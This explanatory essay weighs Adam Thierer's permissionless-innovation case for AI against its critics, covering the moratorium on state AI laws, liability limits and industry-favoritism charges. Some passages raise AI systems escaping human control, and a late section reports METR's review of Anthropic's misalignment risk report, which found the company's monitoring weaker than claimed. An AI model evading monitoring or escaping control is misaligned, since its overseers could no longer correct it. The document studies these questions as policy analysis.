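# Criticisms of Adam Thierer's permissionless innovation approach to AI, and his replies

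## What Thierer argues and how it became a fight over state AI laws

Adam Thierer is an American policy analyst who argues that people should be free to build and release new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), without first getting approval from a public official. He was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, from 2010 to 2022, according to the center's *Adam Thierer* page. He has since worked at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. His books include *Permissionless Innovation* (2014, revised in 2016) and *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020), which defends innovators who do not always conform to legal or social norms.

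Since 2024, Thierer has also urged Congress to stop states from writing their own rules for AI development. Critics of that position, not all of whom are responding to him, say it ignores catastrophic and irreversible harm, serves the technology industry, and overrides democratic experimentation by the states.

### The case for innovation by default

Thierer begins with what he calls the "permission question", which is whether the creators of a new technology must get official approval before they develop and deploy it. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) contrasts two answers. Under the precautionary principle, government may restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. Thierer describes this principle more harshly, as requiring makers to prove that their invention will cause no harm, a test that almost nothing could pass. Under permissionless innovation, the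 law allows new technologies by default, and people deal with problems as they appear.

The default matters because evidence about a new technology is thin on both sides, so whoever carries the burden of proof tends to lose. Thierer puts that burden on those who want to restrict a technology. They must make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm and support it with a cost-benefit analysis. He denies that this position is absolutist, and he leaves government a role. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) applies this argument to AI by comparing computing with cable and satellite. Cable and satellite companies had to follow an agency's rules from the start, whereas computing was "born free", and Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could sell machines and software without a license. Thierer fears that AI will be regulated like cable, and he cites legal scholars who have proposed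 "unlawfulness by default" for algorithmic systems.

Rules written in advance also depend on foresight, which Thierer thinks officials lack. Until the early 1990s, the US government prohibited commercial use of the internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was "anti-social and illegal". Thierer grants that the people behind the ban meant well, but thinks they probably could not imagine what an open network would bring. He also cites radio spectrum. At a 1959 hearing of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the economist Ronald Coase proposed auctioning wireless frequencies and was ridiculed. The commission kept handing out licenses and turned to auctions only in the 1990s. Thierer suggests that personal computers would probably have arrived much later if the FCC had overseen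 computers in the 1950s and decided that only vacuum-tube mainframes served the public interest.

These cases concern benefits that officials missed. Thierer makes the same point about dangers, saying that nobody could have solved all of the internet's privacy and security problems beforehand without stunting the network, but he offers less evidence for this claim. His better argument about dangers is that people learn to manage them by using the technology. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and automobiles, which were all very risky at first and became safer through trial and error.

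Thierer argues that delaying new technology also does harm, which most people never see. He borrows the contrast between a policy's seen and unseen effects from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist. When a product injures someone, there is a victim and perhaps a lawsuit, but when a rule keeps a product from existing, no one knows what they missed. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) includes among the hidden effects of "saying no" lost products, higher prices, weaker growth, fewer jobs and the loss of what people would have learned by experimenting. His examples for AI often come from medicine. Thierer (2024) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that AI was already helping with the early detection and treatment of cancers, strokes, heart disease and sepsis. If so, a slow approval process could lead to deaths as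 well as financial losses.

Thierer prefers ex post remedies, such as lawsuits, that apply after someone has suffered harm over ex ante rules that apply before a company releases a product. He thinks the United States has plenty of ex post remedies. Generally applicable laws, which cover everyone whatever technology they use, already forbid fraud and discrimination. Agencies can recall dangerous products, and injured people can sue for negligence under the common law, which judges make case by case. In testimony to the House in May 2025, Thierer cited a joint statement from the Biden years in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies affirmed that their existing powers covered automated systems. He also cited a 2024 advisory from the Massachusetts attorney general to the same effect.

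Those statements support Thierer's claim that existing law applies to AI. Whether it covers every harm is less certain, and Thierer allows that it may not. In 2024 he asked Congress to make federal departments review their rules so that lawmakers could find any gaps and fill them with targeted remedies. He also assumes that a remedy can still do some good after the harm has occurred, which critics deny for the gravest harms.

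### The internet and nuclear power

Thierer repeatedly cites the histories of two technologies, one that flourished and one that he thinks America needlessly gave up.

The first is US internet policy in the 1990s. The Clinton administration opened the network to commerce. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which largely left the internet alone but included Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. In 1997 the administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which called for the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions. A year later Congress barred discriminatory taxes on online trade. Thierer (2025) points out in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that by 2022 the digital economy supplied about 10 percent of US gross domestic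 product and 8.9 million jobs. Europe chose heavier regulation, and Thierer finds it hard to name a leading global information technology company based there.

The figures show how large the American sector became, but they can't establish why, since the country also had a huge single market, abundant venture capital and a network built with public money. Section 230 is also awkward evidence for his argument, because Thierer says it worked by freeing online firms from the constant threat of lawsuits, yet lawsuits are among the remedies he counts on to deal with harm from AI. The analogy is strongest on licensing, since a great many people opened websites and none of them needed a permit.

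Nuclear power is Thierer's "ultimate example" of loss. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, from March 2025, he says that Americans have "essentially 'precautionary-principled'" it out of existence. In his view, when each new design faces long and costly approval, engineers build fewer plants and so learn less about how to improve them. Giving up a risky technology can also affect safety, because the country keeps the hazards of whatever it uses instead.

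"Out of existence" is an exaggeration. Reactors still generate close to a fifth of US electricity, though the country has completed only a handful of new ones since the mid-1990s. Regulation is also one of several possible causes of the industry's decline, along with construction overruns, cheap natural gas and public fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Thierer nonetheless expects the same to happen to AI. He calls proposals to limit computing power a "war on computation" and compares them to the treatment of nuclear energy.

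### Where he accepts restriction in advance

Thierer allows exceptions. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he accepts at least light precaution where a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and in a table he adds that the harm should be highly probable. He accepts government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas. Because human cloning and genetic experimentation may alter what it means to be human, he finds caution easier to justify for them than for most digital technology. In the R Street interview, he counts weaponized robots among harmful technologies, which he distinguishes from tools that only bring new risks.

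In June 2023, Thierer wrote that precaution may be needed for particular AI uses that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He also thinks international agreements can help against some malicious uses, but he rejects a global regulator as unwise and unworkable. He calls bans and pauses futile because many nations would never give up algorithmic capabilities that their adversaries were developing.

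In the interview, Thierer joins all five conditions for these exceptions with "and". Read literally, the test excludes a catastrophe that is merely possible or ten years away. But he is willing to consider restricting police use of facial recognition, which is not catastrophic in the ordinary sense, so he seems to apply the test more loosely than he states it.

### From a think-tank proposal to a vote in the Senate

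In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium", a temporary federal bar on new AI-specific regulation while lawmakers study the technology. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits him with proposing the idea first. On June 4 he presented it to the Joint Economic Committee. He wanted to halt new AI bureaucracies, licensing systems and liability schemes, and to have federal law preempt, or override, state law.

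Thierer worried that companies would have to obey a patchwork of differing state AI laws at the same time. Colorado had just enacted a law on discrimination by AI systems, and its governor, Jared Polis, complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. That summer the California legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By Thierer's figures, lawmakers across the country introduced 743 AI-related bills in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. Most bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of legislators' interest than of the burden on companies.

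The moratorium was Thierer's second choice. In an April 2025 filing to a House working group, he wrote that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers outright, but he doubted that it could agree on a national framework. He argued that a pause would give small firms and open-source developers "breathing space" and give policymakers time to learn which problems deserved regulation. As precedents, he cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight, then a new industry. Both were narrower than his plan for AI, since the first applied only to taxes and the second only to federal regulators. The tax ban also lasted beyond any learning period, because Congress made it permanent in 2016.

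House Republicans then put their own moratorium into H.R. 1, their 2025 budget bill. Under the text quoted in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, states and their political subdivisions could not, for ten years, enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to ease the deployment of AI, and laws that treated AI the same way as comparable systems without it. States could keep enforcing a general privacy statute, for example, but perhaps not an amendment to it that required impact assessments only from companies using AI models. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the bill did not define "regulating" and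 that courts might have to decide what the term covered.

Thierer had originally proposed halting certain new rules at the federal, state and local levels. The House text restricted only states and their localities, leaving Congress and federal agencies free to act. Because it barred enforcement, it also covered state laws that had already passed.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its portion of the bill on May 14, 2025. On May 21 Thierer defended the moratorium before one of the committee's subcommittees, at a hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership". The opposing witness was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Thierer said that overzealous European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates were burdening American developers. He argued that this would help China and do the most harm to "Little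 Tech", his term for start-ups and small technology firms. He asked the members to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. He added that states could still pass technology-neutral laws.

The House passed the bill the next day. Its sponsors had used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass fiscal measures with a simple majority, which is less support than an ordinary bill often needs. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

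Thierer testified before Congress again on September 18, 2025, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, opposed him. In his written statement, Thierer (2025) said that Congress could try the moratorium again or preempt specific kinds of state law. Under the second option, he proposed that the federal government be mainly responsible for AI development, while states could keep policing AI use after the fact under generally applicable law.

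Under Thierer's plan, states would lose the power to regulate frontier models and the laboratories that build them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, would oversee the models' safety and security. Thierer said that Congress could give both bodies more authority and money. The House moratorium had included no such federal overseer. States could no longer require audits or impact assessments for discrimination before a company released a system, and only the federal government could set ex ante rules on discrimination. A standing working group would try to settle the remaining issues, including common definitions for the child-safety bills then multiplying in the states. Thierer based the plan on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, but supporters and opponents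 of preemption disagree about how far that power reaches.

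## The objection that some AI harms cannot be undone

Thierer takes much of his faith in trial and error from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* inspired *Permissionless Innovation*. Wildavsky warned against "trial without error", the demand to know an experiment's outcome before anyone may try it, because a society that tries fewer new things keeps its existing hazards. Thierer wrote in an online forum comment that he had probably quoted this warning more than any other passage, and that his next book would apply the idea to AI.

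Critics object that people can correct only certain kinds of mistakes. The damage has to stay limited long enough for someone to respond, and victims have to be able to trace it to somebody. Money or a court order has to be able to make good at least part of the loss, and enough people and institutions have to survive to do the correcting. A faulty toaster usually meets these conditions, but some AI harms may not. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because other people will have copied them. Someone deceived by a phone call in a cloned voice may never learn who made it. And if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, the courts and other institutions needed to respond might not survive.

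### Harms that courts cannot repair

Amba Kak made a version of this objection at the May 2025 House hearing where Thierer also testified. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) records that Representative Jan Schakowsky asked Kak which dangers most needed regulation. Kak replied that without state AI laws, ordinary people would have to rely on slow, costly and complicated lawsuits, and that some harms "cannot be remedied at all". She did not mention Thierer in her reply.

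Kak's examples were harms to individuals. She said that a Character.AI chatbot had lured Sewell Setzer III, a depressed 14-year-old from Florida, to suicide. She also described an automated system that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and another that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment insurance fraud. Even if a state repays benefits it wrongly withheld, it can't undo the months a disabled person went without care. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, has sued the chatbot's maker and Google. Thierer favors this kind of remedy, which may push companies to build safer chatbots but can't undo her son's death.

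In his opening statement, Thierer had answered opponents of the moratorium in general by pointing to existing law. That establishes that a victim may have a case, but not that winning it would repair the harm.

Still, irreversible harm to individuals doesn't by itself refute Thierer. Cars and medicines also kill people, and no country bans either. But the United States sets crash standards for cars and requires clinical trials before companies may sell new drugs, so these comparisons also support some rules in advance. Kak's examples make a good case for rules on particular products, such as chatbots for children. The case for rules on frontier models depends more on harms so large that the company responsible could never pay for them.

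### When the damage exceeds the value of the firm

The size of a harm matters because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI firm is worth $100 billion and that releasing its new model carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but courts could take at most $100 billion from the firm, so its expected loss is only $1 billion.

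Suppose that $3 billion of extra testing would remove the risk. Society would come out $7 billion ahead, but the firm would spend $3 billion to save itself $1 billion. If it cared only about money, it would skip the tests. It would also have no financial reason to make the disaster half as bad, because $500 billion of damage would still bankrupt it. When possible damage exceeds a firm's assets, liability gives it only a fraction of the incentive it should have, equal to its assets divided by the damage, which is a tenth in this case. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment has little effect on someone who can't pay it.

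Real firms have other reasons to be careful. Their executives don't want to destroy their company or die in a catastrophe, and insurers or lenders may insist on precautions. Liability also works normally for damage that a firm can afford, which describes most of the harms people now sue AI companies over. For larger risks, lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance or hold more assets. But those requirements would apply before any harm occurred, and the moratorium Thierer proposed in 2024 would have halted new AI liability schemes too.

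The example also shows that two of Thierer's criteria can conflict. He wants regulators to justify restrictions with a cost-benefit analysis, but he would reserve precaution for highly probable harms. An expected loss of $10 billion would easily justify $3 billion of testing, even though a 1 percent risk is not highly probable.

### Kiley's "one shot"

Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican who supports federal preemption, made the point about survival at the September 2025 hearing. According to the House Judiciary Committee's published record, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he questioned whether states could serve as laboratories of democracy for the most powerful AI systems. Experiments are useful when people can repeat them, but Kiley said that this was something "we have to get right" and that "we only get one shot". He cited a widely shared view that AI will reach a kind of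 "escape velocity" once it crosses some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself.

Kiley concluded that Congress should set the rules, and Thierer agrees. But Kiley's premise is a problem for Thierer, because if society has only one chance to get advanced AI right, trial and error is as dangerous for companies as for state legislatures. Kiley seemed to accept some of this. He called for risk assessment and praised incident reporting and transparency about safety protocols, two ideas in a pending California bill, SB 53. He also wanted more federal support for research on safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, because the laboratories "are not necessarily incentivized to do it". He asked the witnesses no questions, so Thierer had no occasion to reply.

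Kiley's threshold is a prediction, and he offered no evidence for it at the hearing. But a person who thinks the threshold is plausible and doubts that anyone would recognize it in time still has reason to want some precaution.

### Critics who address Thierer or his phrase

Few of the people who make this objection name Thierer. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, comes closest. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner 2025) mentions him once, as the "libertarian AI policy wonk" who recommended Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* to her. Postrel contrasts "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, with "stasis", a world that values stability and control.

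Toner uses that contrast to criticize people who worry about AI safety, including many of her own colleagues. She thinks some of them have been too fond of central control. Her examples include the 2023 push to license the training of frontier models and the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better. She especially dislikes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers worldwide real-time surveillance as a defense against inventions that could destroy civilization.

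Thierer could agree with nearly all of Toner's argument so far. But she adds that catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI systems that escape human control, could be "game over for dynamism", since people who are dead or powerless can't experiment. She wants to prevent such outcomes without concentrating power, and she likes transparency, whistleblower protections and independent audits. She would also add "some precautionary friction" before companies openly release frontier models.

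Toner shares Thierer's goal, which makes her essay harder for him to dismiss than most criticism, though it is not a reply to him. If permissionless innovation is meant to keep the future open, its defenders have a reason to restrict the few experiments that could close it. In July 2025, Toner and Thierer appeared together on the first episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), which was about the Senate's rejection of the moratorium. The announced subjects were the bill's politics, procedure and confusing wording, and the future of AI governance.

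Other critics attack the phrase "permissionless innovation" or the attitude behind it. Andrew Maynard uses Thierer's slogan in the title of his essay *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, published on the site Future of Being Human, and asks in the summary what could go wrong as "we prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI. The site files the essay under Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, which suggests that Maynard was responding to Hoffman's use of the idea. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain treat precaution as a hatred of technology, in the service of a "neoliberal and libertarian agenda". They defend a principle of taking precautions before harm is certain, which is milder than the version Thierer usually attacks.

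### Which catastrophes count

Thierer addresses irreversible harm in his 2023 study of existential risk, where he quotes Bostrom's 2002 statement that the approach to such risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer calls Bostrom's work the most important on the subject, but replies that abandoning permissionless innovation for some risks wouldn't make the precautionary principle the right default. He notes that Bostrom thinks stopping technological development would require ending inventive activity nearly everywhere. Bostrom prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

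Thierer doesn't always limit his exceptions as strictly as he did in the March 2025 interview, where a harm had to meet every condition. In *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, a forum post asking for comments on a draft chapter, he lists similar conditions but joins them with "or". He writes that precaution is "most justifiable" when harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb. In the 2023 study, he accepts that killer robots may require some precaution because the risks are tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but he doesn't mention immediacy or probability.

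Most of the argument depends on this difference. Under the "or" version, a small chance that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe might justify rules in advance, and Thierer would have conceded the objection. Rules might come too late to help under the stricter version from the interview.

### Thierer's case against fear and global control

Thierer first replies that people who worry about catastrophe exaggerate. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe a "technopanic", an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. They say journalists competed to publish the most frightening claims, and cite a June 2023 *Time* cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They worry that such coverage distracts from other risks and pushes policymakers toward rules that block useful products.

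They concede that algorithms can pose "real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. Their examples of extreme rhetoric, however, include both a writer's call for an indefinite AI ban inspired by the *Dune* novels and an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that competition among AI systems may favor selfish behavior. Few people would support the ban, but Hendrycks is making a prediction that researchers could examine and perhaps refute, and listing it among alarming statements doesn't refute it.

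Thierer can exaggerate too. In his 2023 study, he writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested considering airstrikes on data centers, "potentially even with nuclear weapons". In the passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data center, and to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent large training runs. That is an extreme position, but he did not propose nuclear strikes on data centers.

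Thierer's second reply is that global control would create its own dangers. Bostrom's options include restricting information and materials, and using surveillance and enforcement to stop destructive acts. Thierer thinks such measures could threaten liberty, and he warns in his forum post that trying to prevent one existential risk can create others, including war. He gives arms control some credit, since the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. But nobody can tell how much of that reduction came from treaties rather than the enormous cost of building the weapons. He argues that AI is less naturally constrained, because code is intangible and people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware.

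That last point is true of small models, but much less true of the frontier models that critics fear most. Thierer recently cited a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Few organizations can afford a share of that, and large data centers are hard to hide. Governments could keep track of the biggest projects without watching every programmer, at least until smaller groups can build equally capable systems.

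His third reply extends his argument about the hidden harms of delay. Thierer calls blocking further innovation the "greatest existential risk of all", because new technology is often the best protection against old dangers. He has a point, since delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies because a treatment arrived two years late. But the strength of his argument depends on the length of the delay. A month of safety tests does much less harm than an indefinite pause, and a society that moves too slowly can usually change its mind later.

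### Federal standards and the Sanders-Casar bill

Thierer's proposed solution is CAISI. At the September 2025 hearing, Representative Laurel Lee asked him how Congress might give CAISI or its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), more authority over frontier models. He replied that states lacked the technical ability and information to do some of this work properly. He also pointed out that CAISI had bipartisan support, since the Biden administration created it and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. He thus explained why he preferred CAISI to the states, but did not say whether it could delay the release of a dangerous model. A body that only publishes advice wouldn't change the incentives of the $100 billion firm.

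Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, agreed with Thierer that European regulation was misguided, and she had opposed an earlier California safety bill. But she doubted that NIST could do the job. According to the House Judiciary Committee record, she said the administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" the agency. If she was right, Thierer's answer depends on Congress rebuilding NIST as well as giving it new powers.

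Representative Ted Lieu then asked what Congress should regulate, now that the moratorium had failed. Thierer said that federal law could build on ideas from California, New York and other states, and that the country had to "balance safety and innovation". He didn't say which ideas he meant, but his answer suggests that he objects more to having many states write safety requirements than to the requirements themselves.

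In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act", which Thierer opposed without reservation. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*, he and Nicholas Thielman write that the bill would pause AI development for an indeterminate period, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. They say it would damage the economy, national security and freedom of speech.

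Thierer and Thielman also see a contradiction in Sanders's proposals. Earlier in 2026 he suggested that the government take a 50 percent stake in frontier AI companies and pay for public programs with the returns. Restricting AI development would shrink those returns, so they suspect that his real aim is government control. But a person can consistently want the public to share in AI profits and accept smaller profits for the sake of safety, just as a government can tax oil companies and still forbid drilling in certain places.

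Their criticism is stronger against the pause. A pause with no clear end would deprive the country of benefits for an unknown period, and rivals abroad might not stop. But a law that made developers test their models and report serious incidents would avoid these problems because it would let them keep building, and officials could learn from the results whether stronger measures were necessary. Thierer's answer to Lieu is compatible with such a federal law, and his attack on the Sanders-Casar bill gives no reason to reject one.

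### What METR found at Anthropic

In his 2023 study, Thierer borrows a definition of threat inflation as raising concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Disinterested analysis of frontier AI is scarce, partly because the companies hold most of the evidence. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published one of the better attempts in October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of July 2026.

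METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. This supports Thierer because a careful outside reviewer did not find that catastrophe was imminent, and because Anthropic opened itself to review without a licensing system. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had already published an independent METR review of an earlier assessment, which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. They did so as practice for obligations that might later arise under Anthropic's own safety policy.

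METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and AI companies are working to remove those limits. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for Wildavsky's theory because people can't correct an error they haven't noticed. If the methods miss a growing danger, people may not clearly see it until it causes harm.

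The review is a limited test of either side because it covers only one company and one kind of danger. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's report also deals with automated AI research and with chemical and biological weapons. METR's finding therefore can't establish how likely AI is to help someone start a pandemic. It also doesn't show that a catastrophe is coming, and critics who want a general pause would need more evidence.

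METR's review of Anthropic's report strengthens the case for inspection. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version, and after seeing them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But a company can stop inviting reviewers at any time unless the law requires it to let them in. Congress could give CAISI a right of access before a release, which would be an ex ante rule but would not require the government to approve every model.

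## The objection that the approach serves the technology industry

AI companies have money at stake in who may inspect their models and which government writes the rules, so many critics see the campaign against state AI laws as a favor to the industry. They often fail to distinguish the claim that the policy would benefit the largest companies from the claim that those companies influence the people who argue for it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a policy can enrich Google even if Google had no influence on the people who proposed it. If industry money had shaped Thierer's work, readers would have reason to check his figures more carefully, but the figures could still be correct.

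### The "giveaway" charge

The day before the House hearing of May 21, 2025, Keesing and Sunderland (2025) wrote in *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction* that Big Tech had "quietly executed a legislative coup" by getting the ten-year moratorium into the budget bill. Schakowsky (2025) called the moratorium a "big handout to Big Tech" in her written statement for the hearing, *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*.

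Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in her spoken remarks. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's official record, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she calls the moratorium "an unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry" and says it would benefit the Big Tech executives who sat behind Donald Trump at his inauguration. Schakowsky and Trahan were attacking the committee's Republicans and their bill. Neither named Thierer, who was there to defend the bill.

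A seat at an inauguration is evidence of access to a president, but not of who gains from a law. Trahan's better argument was that blocking state laws first would leave Congress with less reason to pass a national one, though she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. By her account, Republican leaders killed a bipartisan federal privacy bill in the previous Congress as soon as Big Tech lobbied against it. If the same thing happened with AI, the companies would face neither state nor federal rules.

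Republicans blamed others for the failure of privacy legislation. Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's chairman, said that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier bill when they were in charge. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, said the main opponents were states that wanted to keep their own privacy laws. He hoped that the moratorium would last months rather than years and would get everyone to negotiate. But these accounts all give reason to doubt that Congress would move quickly, and a long delay would suit any company that preferred no rules.

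### Who controls what small companies need

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute made an economic version of the objection. She said that the AI market had seemed open to challengers when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but that two years later it consisted of Big Tech and a few firms that depended on Big Tech to survive. The biggest companies own the enormous resources needed to build ever larger models. They can "play kingmaker" for smaller companies because they control both the inputs those companies need and their routes to customers.

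A start-up that sells software for checking medical bills probably rents a model from a large developer, runs its product on a large company's servers and reaches some customers through an app store. Any of those suppliers could raise its prices or launch a competing product. Repealing every state AI law would leave the start-up just as dependent on them.

Kak also argued that some rules help small companies. When an AI product causes harm, she said, lobbyists for the large developers blame the smaller firm that deployed it, although that firm often lacks the information to understand what went wrong. She wanted developers to disclose more about their systems, including the data used to build them. She also thought the many small businesses that buy AI products needed protection from "snake-oil salesmen".

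Marc Bhargava, a managing director of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, was more optimistic about competition. He told the subcommittee that few people had heard of OpenAI before ChatGPT, and he credited start-ups rather than Big Tech with America's lead over China. But OpenAI grew with Microsoft's money and computers, and Anthropic with support from Amazon and Google, which is close to what Kak described. Both now compete with their backers despite depending on them.

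Thierer inadvertently gave Kak some support. When Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, asked the witnesses how to pay for AI, Thierer pointed to Stargate, a $500 billion investment project, and said that nobody in Europe or China was offering that kind of money. Bentz then told Kak that such sums made him wonder about "the access of the smaller people". Neither witness addressed this, but if competing at the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars, the paperwork states require is a minor obstacle there.

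Kak's argument is less persuasive as a defense of state AI laws. The laws she praised mostly dealt with deepfakes, scams and disclosure, and few would make computing power cheaper or stop a supplier from favoring its own products. Antitrust law addresses those problems more directly, and the moratorium would have left it in force as a generally applicable law.

### Thierer's defense of "Little Tech"

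Thierer's general answer to the charge of favoritism is that a patchwork of state laws protects large incumbents, because they can afford to comply and small firms can't. He defended Little Tech at the May hearing, but Obernolte, not Thierer, used this argument there against the giveaway charge. Obernolte said that Big Tech had the sophistication to handle a thousand state laws, unlike "two innovators in a garage". Only Republicans questioned Thierer, so no Democrat challenged him on the argument in person.

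The argument depends on fixed costs. A lawyer may charge about the same to explain a statute to a company with ten customers as to one with ten million, but the fee is a heavier burden on the smaller company. Kevin Frazier, who has written with Thierer about the moratorium, testified alongside him in September 2025 before the House Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet. Frazier estimated that changing a privacy policy costs about $6,000, for a start-up with about $55,000 a month to spend. One change would use roughly three days of its budget.

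Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, gave higher figures in a letter published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025). It estimated that each time a state adds or amends a privacy law, it costs a start-up $15,000 to $60,000. For a young company with about $50,000 a month to spend, that is nine days to five weeks of spending. Ten such changes would cost $150,000 to $600,000, or three to twelve months of its budget, if the company had to start afresh each time, though it could probably reuse some of the work. Engine's figures don't necessarily conflict with Frazier's, because rewriting a policy is only part of obeying a new law.

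Both sets of figures concern privacy, and nobody at the May hearing had comparable figures for state AI laws. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce for data on the cost of a patchwork of state laws. Heather, whose business lobby supported the moratorium, cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the European Union's AI Act. But he knew of no good data on Colorado's AI law and said it was too early for such estimates.

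Thierer also cited evidence from Europe, quoting a *Wall Street Journal* report that European businesses spend 40 percent of their information technology budgets on complying with regulations. But that figure covers regulation of every kind and doesn't separate small companies from large ones.

Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small companies. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered new models that cost more than $100 million to train, which small start-ups could not have afforded. Start-ups might still have suffered if the developers of those models had raised their prices or stopped releasing open models, but they would not have had to file the paperwork. The House moratorium would have blocked laws that applied only to the richest developers as well as laws that applied to everyone, so protecting Little Tech can justify only part of it.

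Thierer also has to explain why large companies would oppose a patchwork of state laws if it protected them from competition. They might be expected to tolerate it, yet the Chamber supported the moratorium, and by June 2026 the White House was reportedly discussing what major technology firms would give in return for preemption. They probably oppose the patchwork because it costs them money too. If, to use invented numbers, it cost a giant company $50 million a year and a start-up $300,000, preemption would save the giant far more money but might save the start-up from closing. Both sides would then be right about who benefits from the policy.

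### What start-ups asked for

More than 30 founders and executives of small companies signed a letter, organized by the AI Salon, in support of the moratorium. They wrote that a 50-state patchwork would "break startups", but they described the moratorium as a chance for "a reset" and hoped that Congress would then quickly produce clear national standards. Engine also wanted rules "set at a national level". In its letter, it cited Thierer's book when describing permissionless innovation as the usual American model.

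Bhargava was willing to accept federal mandates. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked him whether developers should have to publish model cards, standard documents that describe an AI model's purpose, limits and training data. He said yes, provided the requirements were minimal and industry helped write them. He spoke for start-ups, but not only for small companies, since General Catalyst has also invested in Anthropic.

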